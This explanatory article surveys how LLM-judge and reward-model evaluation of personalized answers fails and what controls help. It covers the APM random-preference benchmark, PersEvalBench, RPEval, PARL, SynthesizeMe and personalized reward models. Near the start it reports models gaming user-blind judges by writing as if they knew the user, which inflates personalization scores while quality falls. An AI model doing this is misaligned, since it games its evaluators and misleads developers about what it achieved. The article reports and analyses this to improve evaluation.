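The paper states that all ratings are on a scale from 1 to 10, and its introduction repeats this when quoting the 0.81 and 1.78. But averages below 1, such as 0.81 and 0.68, are impossible on that scale. Either the judge gave some scores below 1 or the scale was different, and the paper doesn't explain which. This makes the last column unreliable, but the other two personalization columns show the same pattern.

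With a judge that had no user information, the 27B model raised its personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89 by writing as if it knew the user, even though quality fell. That judge could only look for signs of personalization, so this result is not very surprising. With a judge that had a list of attributes, the same approach raised the score less, from 4.87 to 5.48, but this increase is more telling because the judge could compare the answer with the attributes. Warmth raised that score slightly more, to 5.56.

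The larger model also outscored the smaller one on personalization in every column. Its answers were better in general, and the judge apparently counted this as personalization. A developer who saw only these scores might conclude that the larger model adapts better to users, although neither model had a user to adapt to.

### Assigning preferences at random

APM avoids these problems by assigning preferences so that general quality and imitation can't help on average. It describes each simulated user by ten writing attributes, such as enthusiastic, verbose or anxious. For attribute i, aᵢ is 1 if the user writes that way, −1 if they write the opposite way, and 0 if the attribute doesn't apply. APM also has ten principles for answers, such as persuasive, casual or elaborate.

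A hidden table C links the attributes to the principles. The user's preference for principle j is

pⱼ = Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ aᵢ

A positive pⱼ means that the user wants answers to follow the principle, and a negative one means that they want answers to avoid it. The judge gives answer y a score Jⱼ(y) for how strongly it follows each principle, and the reward is

r = Σⱼ pⱼ Jⱼ(y)

The researchers draw a new table at random for each run of the benchmark. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuasion in another.

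Suppose a system ignores the user and writes an answer that the judge scores 8 for persuasiveness. If persuasiveness is the only principle that matters to the user, and C is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the reward is 8 half the time and −8 the other half, so it averages 0. If the judge is biased and scores the answer 10, the rewards are 10 and −10, which still average 0.

The general theorem assumes that every entry of C has an average of zero and that C is independent of the user's attributes, the request and the answer. The proof has four steps.

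1. Substituting the formula for pⱼ makes the reward a sum of terms Cⱼᵢ × aᵢ × Jⱼ(y).
2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it is enough to find the average of each term.
3. Because C is independent of everything else, the average of each term is the average of Cⱼᵢ times the average of aᵢ × Jⱼ(y).
4. The average of Cⱼᵢ is zero, so every term is zero, and so is the expected reward.

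The judge's scores appear only in the second factor of step 3, which is multiplied by zero, so the proof holds whatever bias the scores have. It also doesn't require the scores to be independent of the user's attributes, so it still holds if the style of a request influences the answer.

A system can earn a positive expected reward only if its answers depend on C, which requires learning something about the table. APM lets systems learn this in training, where they can get scores from simulated users. The systems must then recognize a new user's attributes from that user's earlier messages. Guessing from stereotypes, such as assuming that enthusiastic people want casual answers, earns no reward on average because the table is random.

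Many benchmarks report how often one answer beats another, and preferences that average zero don't guarantee an even split. If a preference is 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4, its average is zero, but an answer that follows the principle more strongly wins only a quarter of the time. Spohn and colleagues therefore also prove that if a user's preferences are as likely to be p as −p, two answers that ignore the user each win half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

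They also applied the idea to the imitation test by replacing the judge's score for each answer and principle with 11 minus that score half the time. This makes the expected average 5.5 for any answer that ignores the user. The four sets of answers averaged between 5.40 and 5.52, and the answers that imitated personalization averaged 5.42.

### What random preferences gain and lose

APM's main advantage is a known baseline. A generic but well-written answer has an expected reward of zero, whereas nobody knows what it should score on an ordinary personalization scale. A reliably positive result is therefore evidence that the system has learned about users' preferences. A single run can still differ from zero by chance, and the main results average ten random tables.

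The best method trained a classifier to predict each user's strongest preference from two earlier messages, then instructed the model to follow it. With Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting answers beat the model's ordinary answers in about 64% of comparisons without a tie (a win-to-loss ratio of 1.79). When the model was given the correct preference instead of a predicted one, that rose to about 74% (a ratio of 2.88). But the classifier method also lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a developer still needs to measure correctness separately.

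The theorem guarantees a fair baseline but not a good judge. A judge that gave every answer the same score would also produce an average reward of zero, but it would detect no personalization. Spohn and colleagues therefore chose a judge whose scores for following and avoiding a principle roughly mirrored each other. For example, an answer that scores 8 for being persuasive should score about 3 for avoiding persuasion.

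The random table also removes useful real-life connections between how people write and what answers they want. A manager who writes in a hurry probably wants a short answer, and a good assistant should notice this. In APM, a terse user might want casual answers in one run and gentle ones in the next, so a system that kept its answers short would get no credit for it on average. The users and their messages are also synthetic, so no real person has said which answer they preferred.

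APM varies the weights and directions of its criteria, but its list of ten principles is fixed, and the systems have it in advance. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the benchmark to predefined aspects of style. APM has no criterion for sample replies based on school projects either, even if the applicant mainly wants those.

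## Does telling the judge about the user solve the problem?

A personalized judge is an LLM judge whose prompt includes a description or history of the user. Its verdict can change from one user to the next, so the ceiling on user-blind judges doesn't apply. In tests, these judges were reliable when the prompt stated what the user wants, but much less reliable when they had to infer this from a profile or past conversations.

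In the interview example, a developer could give the judge a profile of the manager (47 years old, works in sales, has a degree), transcripts of the manager's earlier chats, or a plain statement that the manager wants something readable in two minutes. Only the statement would make it easy for the judge to choose between the walkthrough and the checklist.

### Predicting a choice from a profile

An early test came from Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*. They gave models a profile of a real person, a question and two responses, and asked which response that person would prefer. The correct answer came from the person's own record. The profiles and responses came from four datasets:

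- PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers
- OpinionQA, with people's answers to US opinion surveys
- Empathic Conversations, with people's reactions to news articles
- Personal Reddit, with posts that hint at the writer's age, location or income

The table shows how often two of the judges chose correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 94.6% | 94.9% |
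| PRISM | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 62.9% |
| Empathic Conversations | 59.1% | 50.7% |

These models are now old. The high scores on Personal Reddit are also weak evidence of personalization, because one of the two responses openly reflects the profile. Dong and colleagues compare the task to knowing that someone enjoys outdoor activities and choosing between "I love hiking" and a preference for watching movies indoors.

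They attribute the weaker results mainly to "persona sparsity", meaning that a profile often lacks the facts relevant to the question. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't tell you what they like to drink.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers cut each profile down to one fact, the person's religion, and ran GPT-4 again. By their counts, its accuracy on OpinionQA was 59% with religion alone and 63% with the full profile. On PRISM, accuracy was 73% both times, so the rest of the profile added nothing. GPT-4 was probably recognizing which answer was better in general, which a judge told nothing about the user can also do.

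People given the same profiles were about as accurate as GPT-4. Three crowd workers predicted each of 300 OpinionQA answers, and their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. A more capable judge might get a little more out of such profiles, but it can't recover facts they don't contain.

### What filtering by certainty gains

Dong and colleagues also asked each judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. GPT-4's verdicts with a certainty of at least 80 were right 80% of the time on OpinionQA and 90% on PRISM, but they made up only 16% of its OpinionQA verdicts and 12% of its PRISM verdicts. Its other verdicts were right 60% of the time on OpinionQA and 70% on PRISM. Only 4 of 506 verdicts on Empathic Conversations reached the threshold.

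The method also depends on the judge's ability to estimate its own certainty. GPT-3.5 rated 97% of its OpinionQA verdicts as highly certain, but only 57% of those were correct. Cohere's Command R+ gave that rating to only two of about 3,000 verdicts. Letting judges declare a tie was even less useful, because they rarely did.

Filtering may also remove the cases that matter most for personalization. When GPT-4 knew only people's religion, 92 of its PRISM verdicts still passed the threshold, and 88% of those were right. Dong and colleagues explain that many PRISM pairs have one clearly better answer regardless of the profile. A developer who keeps only the confident verdicts may therefore be measuring general quality again. Given little information about the manager, a well-calibrated judge would report low certainty when choosing between the walkthrough and the checklist, and the developer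 would discard the pair.

A profile can also change a judge's scores without changing which answer it prefers. If the manager's profile lowers the scores of both interview answers by a point, for example, the judge still recommends the same one. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, had six models rate search results in different roles, such as a domain expert or a fact-checker. The roles mostly made the models stricter or more lenient and seldom reversed a judgment. This evidence is indirect because the roles described the assessor, not the person searching.

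### Judging how an answer uses a user's history

Past conversations usually contain more relevant facts than a demographic profile. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can use these facts in 403 scenarios. Each scenario has a conversation history (27 turns on average), a new request and two responses, one that uses the history correctly and one that contains a deliberate error.

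The judge reads one response at a time and gives one of three verdicts. "Right" means the response uses the history appropriately. "Under" means it neglects relevant information, and "over" means it uses irrelevant information or gives information too much weight.

In one scenario, a user looking for a college program insists that it be fully online because their working hours are unpredictable. Later, the user gets a regular shift and agrees that a hybrid program would be fine. The right response recommends a local university, while the wrong one still looks for online programs only.

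Before a model wrote each conversation, the researchers specified whether the response should ignore each fact about the user, take it into account, or treat it as a requirement. Here the response should treat the user's willingness to consider hybrid programs as a requirement and ignore the old online-only rule. The nine types of error are different ways of departing from such a specification.

| Error | What the response does | Best reported recognition |
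|---|---|---|
| Complete omission | Recommends a gym's nutrition station for a child, forgetting her severe peanut allergy | 65.9% |
| Partial omission | Recommends Android devices as required, but above the $80 budget | 61.5% |
| Explicit violation | Tells a nurse on rotating shifts to join a fixed-time program | 57.4% |
| Irrelevant use | Brings the user's dislike of tribute bands into a restaurant choice | 78.1% |
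| Scope leakage | Brings a rental host's own cancellation policy into a question about booking dinner | 70.5% |
| Unsupported inference | Assumes a tight party budget because the user once skipped an expensive trip | 90.7% |
| Stale information | Follows the old online-only rule | 77.4% |
| Over-dominance | Gives a preference more influence than it should have | 42.6% |
| Underweighting | Mentions a fixed daycare pickup time, then plays it down | 93.2% |

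The first three errors are under-personalization and the next three are over-personalization. The last three involve misapplied information, which can mean neglecting one fact while overusing another. Either "under" or "over" therefore counts as correct for these three, which makes credit somewhat easier to get.

Liu and colleagues tested five judges but published individual results for only four: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B. They withheld Claude Opus 4.6's results because of release restrictions, so the best judge they tested may be missing from the published results.

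Recognition rates need to be read alongside the share of right responses that a judge wrongly rejects. A judge that always answered "over" would get credit for recognizing 67.7% of the errors, but it would also reject every right response. None of the four judges recognized more than that. Kimi K2.5 came closest. It recognized 66.5% of the errors and rejected 24.6% of the right responses. Qwen3-32B rejected only 2.5% of the right responses but recognized 32.0% of the errors.

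### Where people did better, and where they didn't

Two graduate students judged the responses from 100 of the scenarios with the same information as the judges.

| | Under-personalization | Over-personalization | Misapplied information | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two people | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
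| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

Each person identified 34 of the 36 cases of under-personalization, while Kimi K2.5 identified 23. These errors can be hard to notice because the response may look complete. For example, a recommendation of the gym's nutrition station doesn't mention that the user's child has an allergy, so the judge has to retrieve that fact and identify it as relevant.

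People recognized only 56.3% of the over-personalized responses, fewer than Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 did. Kimi K2.5 did better partly because it rejects responses readily, including 26% of the right ones. GLM-5's lead over people amounts to one or two responses out of 40.

The annotators may also have disagreed with the researchers about what counts as too much personalization. A remark about tribute bands in restaurant advice is odd, but some users wouldn't mind it. When the same two people decided for themselves how each fact should affect the response and then settled their differences, their answers matched the researchers' specification 86.3% of the time, so some of their apparent misses may be reasonable differences of opinion.

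This doesn't excuse most of the judges' errors. When a judge disagreed with the benchmark, both people agreed with the benchmark in 72.8% of cases, and both disagreed with it in only 7.8%.

### Mistaking one fault for its opposite

The five judges made 650 judgments of under-personalized responses and labeled the response "over" in 173 of them (26.6%). Some of these responses contained a second, unintended error, but when Liu and colleagues excluded those that either annotator had flagged for this, the rate was still 21.1%.

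In all 173 cases, the judge's explanation cited something relevant that the user had actually said, but the judge was wrong about whether or how much it applied. This can be worse for a developer than a missed error. If an assistant ignores a user's budget and the judge reports that the assistant relied too heavily on the user's history, the developer may adjust the assistant to use even less of that history.

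### Does more or clearer history help?

History does help judges. In a separate test on 50 scenarios, they judged both responses in a pair correctly 38.8% of the time when given only the latest request and 64.0% of the time when given the full history.

The conversation history mainly helped the judge recognize correct responses. When the researchers deleted the turns with the relevant information, false alarms rose from 12.4% to 67.6%, while recognition of errors fell only from 64.4% to 60.8%. Deleting the same number of unrelated turns hardly changed either figure. A judge that can't see where the user mentioned a fact may conclude that the assistant made it up. A developer who shortens the history to save money could therefore penalize an assistant for remembering correctly.

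Pointing judges to the right evidence helped little. Highlighting the relevant turns within the full history raised the four judges' recognition rates by 1.5 to 4.0 percentage points. Showing only those turns left recognition about the same and raised the average false-alarm rate to 24.0%. In most of the false alarms the researchers checked, the judge would have needed the surrounding conversation to see that the response was right.

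These results suggest that weighing the evidence is harder for judges than finding it. GLM-5 recognized 69.6% of errors that involved a clear boundary, such as whether a preference belonged to the user or was still current, and 58.7% of errors that involved how strong a preference was or how far it extended to another task.

Different instructions mainly changed how strict the judges were. When Kimi K2.5 had to identify the evidence before giving a verdict, it caught more errors (71.0%) but also rejected more correct responses (29.0%). When it had to fill in a table of which facts applied, both figures fell, to 60.3% and 16.1%.

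### Comparing two responses is easier

Judges did much better when they saw the right and wrong responses side by side. They chose the right one 89.0% of the time, and made the same choice when the order was swapped for 90.5% of pairs.

When judges instead scored each response separately from 1 to 5, they gave the right response the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs. Another 35.9% were ties, so the wrong response scored higher in only about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would raise accuracy to about 81%, so most of the difference between the two methods comes from ties.

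This helps a developer who needs to choose between two candidate answers, but a pairwise verdict doesn't show whether the winner is acceptable, or whether the loser used too much information or too little. The benchmark also pairs a correct response with one that has a single planted error. Real answers often have different faults, and the judge has to decide which matters more to the user.

The data are also synthetic, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios, conversations and responses. Its writing style probably doesn't explain the results, because the judges' accuracy on pairs changed by only half a percentage point when Mistral Large 3 rewrote the responses. A bigger concern is that 12 of the 100 wrong responses that people checked didn't contain the intended error. The researchers corrected those 12, but at the same rate, about 36 of the other 303 scenarios would have the same problem.

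### Complaints from real users

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic evaluation of MyScholarQA, a system that writes research reports, with the opinions of people using it for their own work. The system first infers a profile of the user from papers they select. When the user asks a question, it proposes actions, such as adding a section on a particular topic, and then writes a report that follows the ones the user approves.

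In tests of the system with simulated users, an LLM judge with information about the user preferred personalized actions to generic ones in more than 90% of comparisons. But in a pilot study, five real users liked both kinds about equally, at around 60%.

In the main study, 21 computer science researchers used the system in 90-minute interviews, bringing five papers and three questions each. They made 1,044 judgments about its profiles, actions and reports, and were satisfied 73% of the time. From the remaining complaints, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common flaws that their automatic metrics had missed:

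- Profiles used the wrong terms for the user's field, generalized from a few papers, presented a convention of the whole field as a personal trait, or drew a false contrast between what the user did and didn't do.
- Proposed actions were too narrow or strayed from the question.
- Reports were too vague, had the wrong format, or ignored part of an approved action.

Excessive narrowness accounted for 43.8% of complaints about actions, and vagueness for 38.0% of complaints about reports. Users also had rarer complaints that an automatic metric might never detect, such as profile statements that were accurate but unimportant to the person they described.

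The researchers then tested whether LLM judges could predict these reactions when told what to look for. Four judges received the information the user had seen, a definition of the flaw and six examples. For each output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one chosen for having the most similar style. A judge that always predicted "liked" would be right two thirds of the time, and none of the four did significantly better.

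This is less damning than it sounds. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 60% of the disliked outputs and 70% of the liked ones. Its overall accuracy is

(1/3) × 0.60 + (2/3) × 0.70 = 0.67

which only equals the baseline, although the judge clearly has some information about what users like.

The test was also small. Users were dissatisfied 27% of the time, which left about 280 complaints across all the flaws. A flaw with 30 complaints would have 90 test items. After correcting for 36 comparisons (four judges and nine flaws), a judge would need more than 80% accuracy to beat the baseline significantly. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a very accurate judge than against a moderately useful one.

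MyScholarQA's users were also judging an unusual product. One researcher classified their complaints, and a second checked a sample of 60 judgments. But the study collected verdicts from the people the answers were for, which most of this research does not do. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalization from a major 2025 conference and found that only two included studies with real end users.

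### When outsiders judge for the user

Other studies use real conversations but ask outsiders to judge the results. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), models extracted facts about 47 people from their chatbot conversations, and the researchers paired these facts with new requests. Three annotators decided which facts should affect the response. Each marked about 20% as relevant, while five LLMs marked between 40% and 60%.

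The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with people. Average kappa was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators and 0.30 between models and annotators. Agreement among several LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Training can correct some of this overuse of facts. Training a small model on the annotators' labels raised its F1 on the relevance task from 0.42 to 0.64, while the best model without such training reached 0.52.

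Quality was harder to judge. The researchers had models write a generic response and a personalized one that used only facts most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators rated the personalized response no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. LLM judges rated the personalized responses higher than people did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.37. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3.

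Several open-weight judges favored responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, much as judges in the previous section rewarded imitated personalization. People's ratings hardly depended on such mentions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated responses with these mentions 0.39 points lower.

The low correlations say as much about the annotators as about the judges, since the annotators' own ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325 with each other. If k raters have an average correlation of r, one more rater of the same kind should correlate with their average at about

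kr / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

For three raters and r = 0.325, this gives 0.44 as the expected correlation between a fourth annotator and the average of the other three. If the judges' figures are also correlations with the annotators' average, the best judge was not far below that. None of these annotators was the person whose conversations the models had used. Zhang and colleagues write that ideally that person would do the judging.

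Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, had similar trouble finding a human standard. They studied "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks instead of using benchmark scores. To automate this, they rewrote coding problems to suit four invented users and had LLM judges compare models' answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalized ones, a large reversal if the judges are right.

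Six graduate students checked a sample of the judges' verdicts on other pairs of models.

| Average agreement | Original problems | Personalized problems |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 94% | 40% |
| Between people and LLM judges | 89% | 50% |
| Between LLM judges | 91% | 100% |

The sample included only eight comparisons on personalized problems, and Itzhak and colleagues call those results inconclusive. The perfect agreement between judges means little, because the researchers had selected comparisons on which judges largely agreed. Personalized problems also tended to produce longer answers. The students said they sometimes skimmed these answers and found it hard to assess technical preferences they didn't share.

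The 89% agreement on original problems supports the judges' verdicts on those problems, but not their personalized verdicts, which produced the reversal. But the low agreement between people doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because there was no reliable human verdict to compare them with.

### Checking a preference or working it out

Some studies report much higher agreement. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that tests whether assistants use stored preferences when, and only when, they apply. A GPT-4.1 judge rates the severity of five faults from 0 to 5, including failing to use a relevant preference and limiting an answer to a preference that doesn't apply. Its ratings agreed with those of human annotators at a kappa of 0.87.

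This is a quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A one-point difference counts 1/25 as much as a five-point one, so small disagreements barely lower the result.

More importantly, the judge's prompt states what the user really wants. In one example, a parent who likes high-protein food asks for fresh vegetable dishes for a child. The benchmark specifies that the answer should ignore the parent's preference for protein, so the judge only has to detect that the assistant added chicken, beef and shrimp anyway. The two annotators followed the same guidelines as the judge. The researchers had also removed test cases in which an annotator still disputed the label for what the user wanted.

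In the same paper, Feng and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 without that help. They gave it a request and a preference and asked whether an answer should ignore the preference, take it into account or follow it strictly. GPT-4.1 was right 53% of the time, compared with 95% for people. When the correct choice was to ignore the preference, it was right only 28% of the time, compared with 86% for people. Removing disputed cases probably raised the human figures, but the gap is very large. GPT-4.1 agreed closely with people when it was told what the user wanted, but it often failed to infer this from the request and the preference.

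The two kinds of study therefore test different abilities. In RPEval's judge validation, the judge checks an answer against a stated preference. The judge in RealPref, which also agreed closely with people, received the preference too. PersEvalBench describes the role of each preference in almost the same terms as RPEval, but hides that role from the judge, which has to infer it before checking the answer.

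A rough model shows how much the inference step can cost. Suppose a judge works out the user's preference with probability a and then picks the better of two answers with probability c. Otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is

ac + (1 − a) / 2

If c is 0.95, about GPT-4's accuracy on Personal Reddit, then GPT-4's 63.5% accuracy on OpinionQA corresponds to an a of 0.30. GPT-4 did about as well there as a judge given the person's preference in 30% of cases and guessing in the rest.

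A high agreement figure is therefore useful to a developer only if the judge has the same kind of information in practice. In a test set, someone can write down the correct preference for each case, but real users often leave theirs unstated. If the manager does write "keep it to five lines", even a user-blind judge can check whether the answer complies.

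## What evaluates personalized answers better?

Evaluators that learn from a user's history can beat the same models without it, but usually by only a few percentage points. In one comparison, a reward model with no information about the user predicted individual preferences better than every personalized LLM judge. A sound evaluation therefore needs controls that show how much of an evaluator's accuracy comes from information about the user.

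### Learning criteria from a user's writing

Qiu and colleagues introduced a method called PARL (Preference-Aware Rubric Learning) in May 2026. It writes a separate rubric for each user. A small language model, the rubric generator, reads up to ten of the user's latest texts and proposes yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a text uses short sentences. PARL checks each criterion against those same texts and, at its strictest setting, keeps only the ones that every text satisfies. The score of a new text is then

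S(y) = (criteria that y satisfies) / (criteria in the rubric)

If the manager's emails produce four criteria and a new draft satisfies three, the draft scores 0.75.

These steps alone can produce criteria that almost any competent text would satisfy, such as staying on topic. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the generator to find criteria that separate the user from imitators. They hold back the user's most recent text and compare it with five texts that models wrote for the same task, four of them with help from the user's history. The main part of the training reward is

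Γ = Π σ(20 × (S(user's text) − S(model's text)))

where Π multiplies the results for the five model texts and σ is the same function as in the model of position bias. In training, S averages the probabilities that a text satisfies each criterion. If the user's text scores 0.9 and every model text scores 0.8, each factor is 0.88 and the product is 0.53. If all six texts score the same, the product is only 0.03. A single model text that scores above the user's pulls the whole product down, so the generator has to find criteria that even the best imitation fails.

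One version, PARL-A, also multiplies the reward by the score of the user's own text, which keeps the criteria accurate for the user. PARL-B omits this factor.

### How well do the learned criteria work?

Qiu and colleagues tested the rubrics on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. The table shows the share of texts that satisfied every criterion in PARL-A's rubric for the user.

| | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
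|---|---|---|---|
| User's own text | 0.931 | 0.848 | 0.832 |
| Best imitation | 0.905 | 0.770 | 0.814 |
| Difference | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| Model without the user's history | 0.272 | 0.219 | 0.331 |

The rubrics easily separate users' texts from generic ones, but separate them from the best imitation only by small margins. On Amazon reviews, the margin is about 58 of 2,242 users, which is statistically significant but hard to interpret. A perfect imitation should score the same as the user's text, so a small margin could mean that the rubric is weak or that the imitation is good.

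Training made the rubrics more usable. The generator found at least one valid criterion for only 49% of Amazon users before training, compared with 99% afterward. But when the researchers rewarded the generator only for high scores on users' own texts, its criteria became so permissive that nearly every Amazon text passed, including the generic ones.

The researchers also gave an LLM judge the same histories and asked it to score texts from 1 to 5. It did reasonably well on Amazon reviews. On Reddit posts, it scored some generic texts above the users' own, and on headlines its scores showed no clear pattern. This suggests that access to a user's history isn't enough. But the comparison favors PARL, whose generator was trained on this task, while the judge was only prompted.

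### Does a user's writing show what they want to read?

PARL learns from what users write, so, like benchmarks that use a person's own text as the reference, it may not show which answer that person would find helpful. The manager's emails might produce the criteria "under 100 words" and "no introduction". These would correctly favor the checklist, but only because the manager happens to write the way they like to read. Criteria from the applicant's school essays, such as "writes in the first person", would count against both interview answers.

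Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that only users can define their own preferences and that PARL is a proxy. Training PARL on answers that users had liked and rejected could bring it closer to measuring their preferences, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Learning from a user's choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthesizeMe, a three-step method that builds a prompt for an LLM judge from users' choices between pairs of answers.

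1. A model guesses which answer the user preferred in each past pair and explains why. The method discards the explanations behind wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times on random samples and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's other choices.
2. The model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user's preferences.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method repeats the first step to select the most informative past choices as examples.

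A correct guess can still come with a wrong explanation. If the applicant chose the walkthrough, it could have been for its sample replies, length or reassuring tone. Testing explanations on other choices helps, but users often had only 5 to 15 pairs.

The researchers tested the method on 131 users from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. They kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. The table shows how often evaluators based on Llama 3.3 70B predicted the user's choice.

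| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without user information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| User-blind reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Reward model with persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The judge improved because of the examples. Personas alone didn't help this model, perhaps because a summary leaves out details that the choices contain.

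The user-blind reward model did better than any of the judges, but it had trained on thousands of other choices from the same two sources. Choosing pairs on which LLM judges disagreed may also have lowered the judges' scores more than the reward model's. Even so, many of these choices were predictable without any information about the user, and adding personas improved the reward model by less than a point, which is within the margin of error.

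The researchers also checked the personas against what PRISM's participants had said they wanted from an assistant. GPT-4o-mini rated the persona a strong match for the right user in 56.1% of cases and for a randomly chosen user in 46% to 47%, so many of the personas were general enough to fit a large share of users.

### Recording how someone decides

For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He and colleagues collected the reasons behind people's choices as well as the choices themselves. 32 trained annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, then watched replays of their sessions and explained each decision. The LLM judge receives one to eight of an annotator's past decisions, with or without these explanations and a log of the annotator's clicks. It first predicts whether the annotator has a preference and, if so, predicts which answer they prefer.

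Given eight of an annotator's past decisions with explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 58.1% of that annotator's harmlessness verdicts, compared with 48.2% without any past decisions. For helpfulness, the figures were 55.8% and 50.0%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, because there were three possible verdicts, including "neutral". Adding the interface logs usually lowered accuracy.

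Some of this improvement could come from seeing any worked examples, so the researchers also gave the judge another annotator's decisions. Averaged over the setups, the judge did better with the target annotator's own decisions, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 points for helpfulness, so part of the gain depended on whose decisions it saw.

However, *PERSONAJUDGE* didn't reliably beat a rule that always predicts an annotator's most frequent verdict. That rule is useless for choosing between answers, particularly if the verdict is "neutral", but it shows how much response habits alone can raise accuracy. When annotators disagreed with the majority, the judge predicted their exact verdict 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. Both figures are only slightly above the 33% expected from random guessing, so the judge recovered little of how these annotators differed from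 the majority, although He and colleagues note that a judge that always followed the majority would score zero on these cases.

### Personalized reward models

A personalized reward model learns to score answers differently for different users. One method, PAL, treats each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences. In simplified form, the score is

r(x, y, u) = Σₖ wₖ(u) rₖ(x, y)

where rₖ scores the answer for the k-th typical user and wₖ(u) is how closely u resembles that user. Suppose one typical user cares only about guidance and another only about speed. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the applicant then reproduce the earlier ratings of 4.2 for the walkthrough and 2.6 for the checklist, while the reverse weights reproduce the manager's 1.8 and 4.4. The model needs to learn only a few weights for each new user. Another method, VPL, instead represents the user as a vector that it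 infers from earlier choices.

In Ryan and colleagues' tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, two personalized methods, PAL and VPL, reached 60.6% on Chatbot Arena and 58.3% on PRISM, respectively. A reward model of the same size that had no information about the user reached 69.0% on Chatbot Arena and 61.7% on PRISM. However, it had the advantage of also training on data from people who had made too few choices for a personalized method.

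*Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma and colleagues, tests whether evaluators can find the answer that meets a particular user's criteria. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user. The highest accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on lifestyle questions when it had no information about the user.

Reward models became less accurate when given raw user profiles. When a separate model first converted the profile into likely criteria, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no profile. Given the user's true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash reached 97.8% to 99.1% accuracy. As in the tests of personalized judges, the main difficulty was inferring what the user wanted.

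Ma and colleagues suggest that user-blind models did better than chance because personal criteria overlap with generally good advice. One user's criteria, for example, included communicating with a supervisor, which most people would recommend for a problem at work. A difference in general quality may also have helped. For helpfulness, annotators rated the answers that met the personal criteria 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 and the others 4.3 to 4.6.

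Accuracy on the benchmark didn't reliably show which reward model would be most useful. The researchers had six reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, then scored the picks using an LLM judge that had the true criteria. The least accurate model's picks scored second highest. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the picks was 0.26, but with so few models, that is little evidence of a relationship.

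### What a sound evaluation would combine

A developer should score shared requirements, such as correctness, separately from fit with the user. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that giving eight models a persona made all of them worse at following instructions. Suppose a checklist suits the manager perfectly but names the wrong company, so it scores 5 for fit and 1 for correctness. Its average is 3, the same as an answer that scores 3 on both. With separate scores, the developer can reject the checklist for its error before considering fit.

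Fit scores need checking against users' own ratings, since real users of MyScholarQA found faults that automatic metrics missed. The applicant and the manager should each rate both interview answers without knowing which one the system generated for them.

A swapped-user control then has the judge score the same two answers for each user. The result can be expressed as one number:

D = [s(walkthrough, applicant) − s(checklist, applicant)] − [s(walkthrough, manager) − s(checklist, manager)]

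If the judge favors one answer in general, that preference appears in both brackets and cancels out. If it is stricter for one user, both scores in that user's bracket fall equally and their difference stays the same. D therefore measures only how much the comparison between the answers depends on the user. (APM's random preferences serve a similar purpose for simulated users.)

The table compares the users' own ratings with three hypothetical judges.

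| | Walkthrough, applicant | Checklist, applicant | Walkthrough, manager | Checklist, manager | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own ratings | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| User-blind judge | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Judge that is stricter for the manager | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Judge that uses the profile weakly | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

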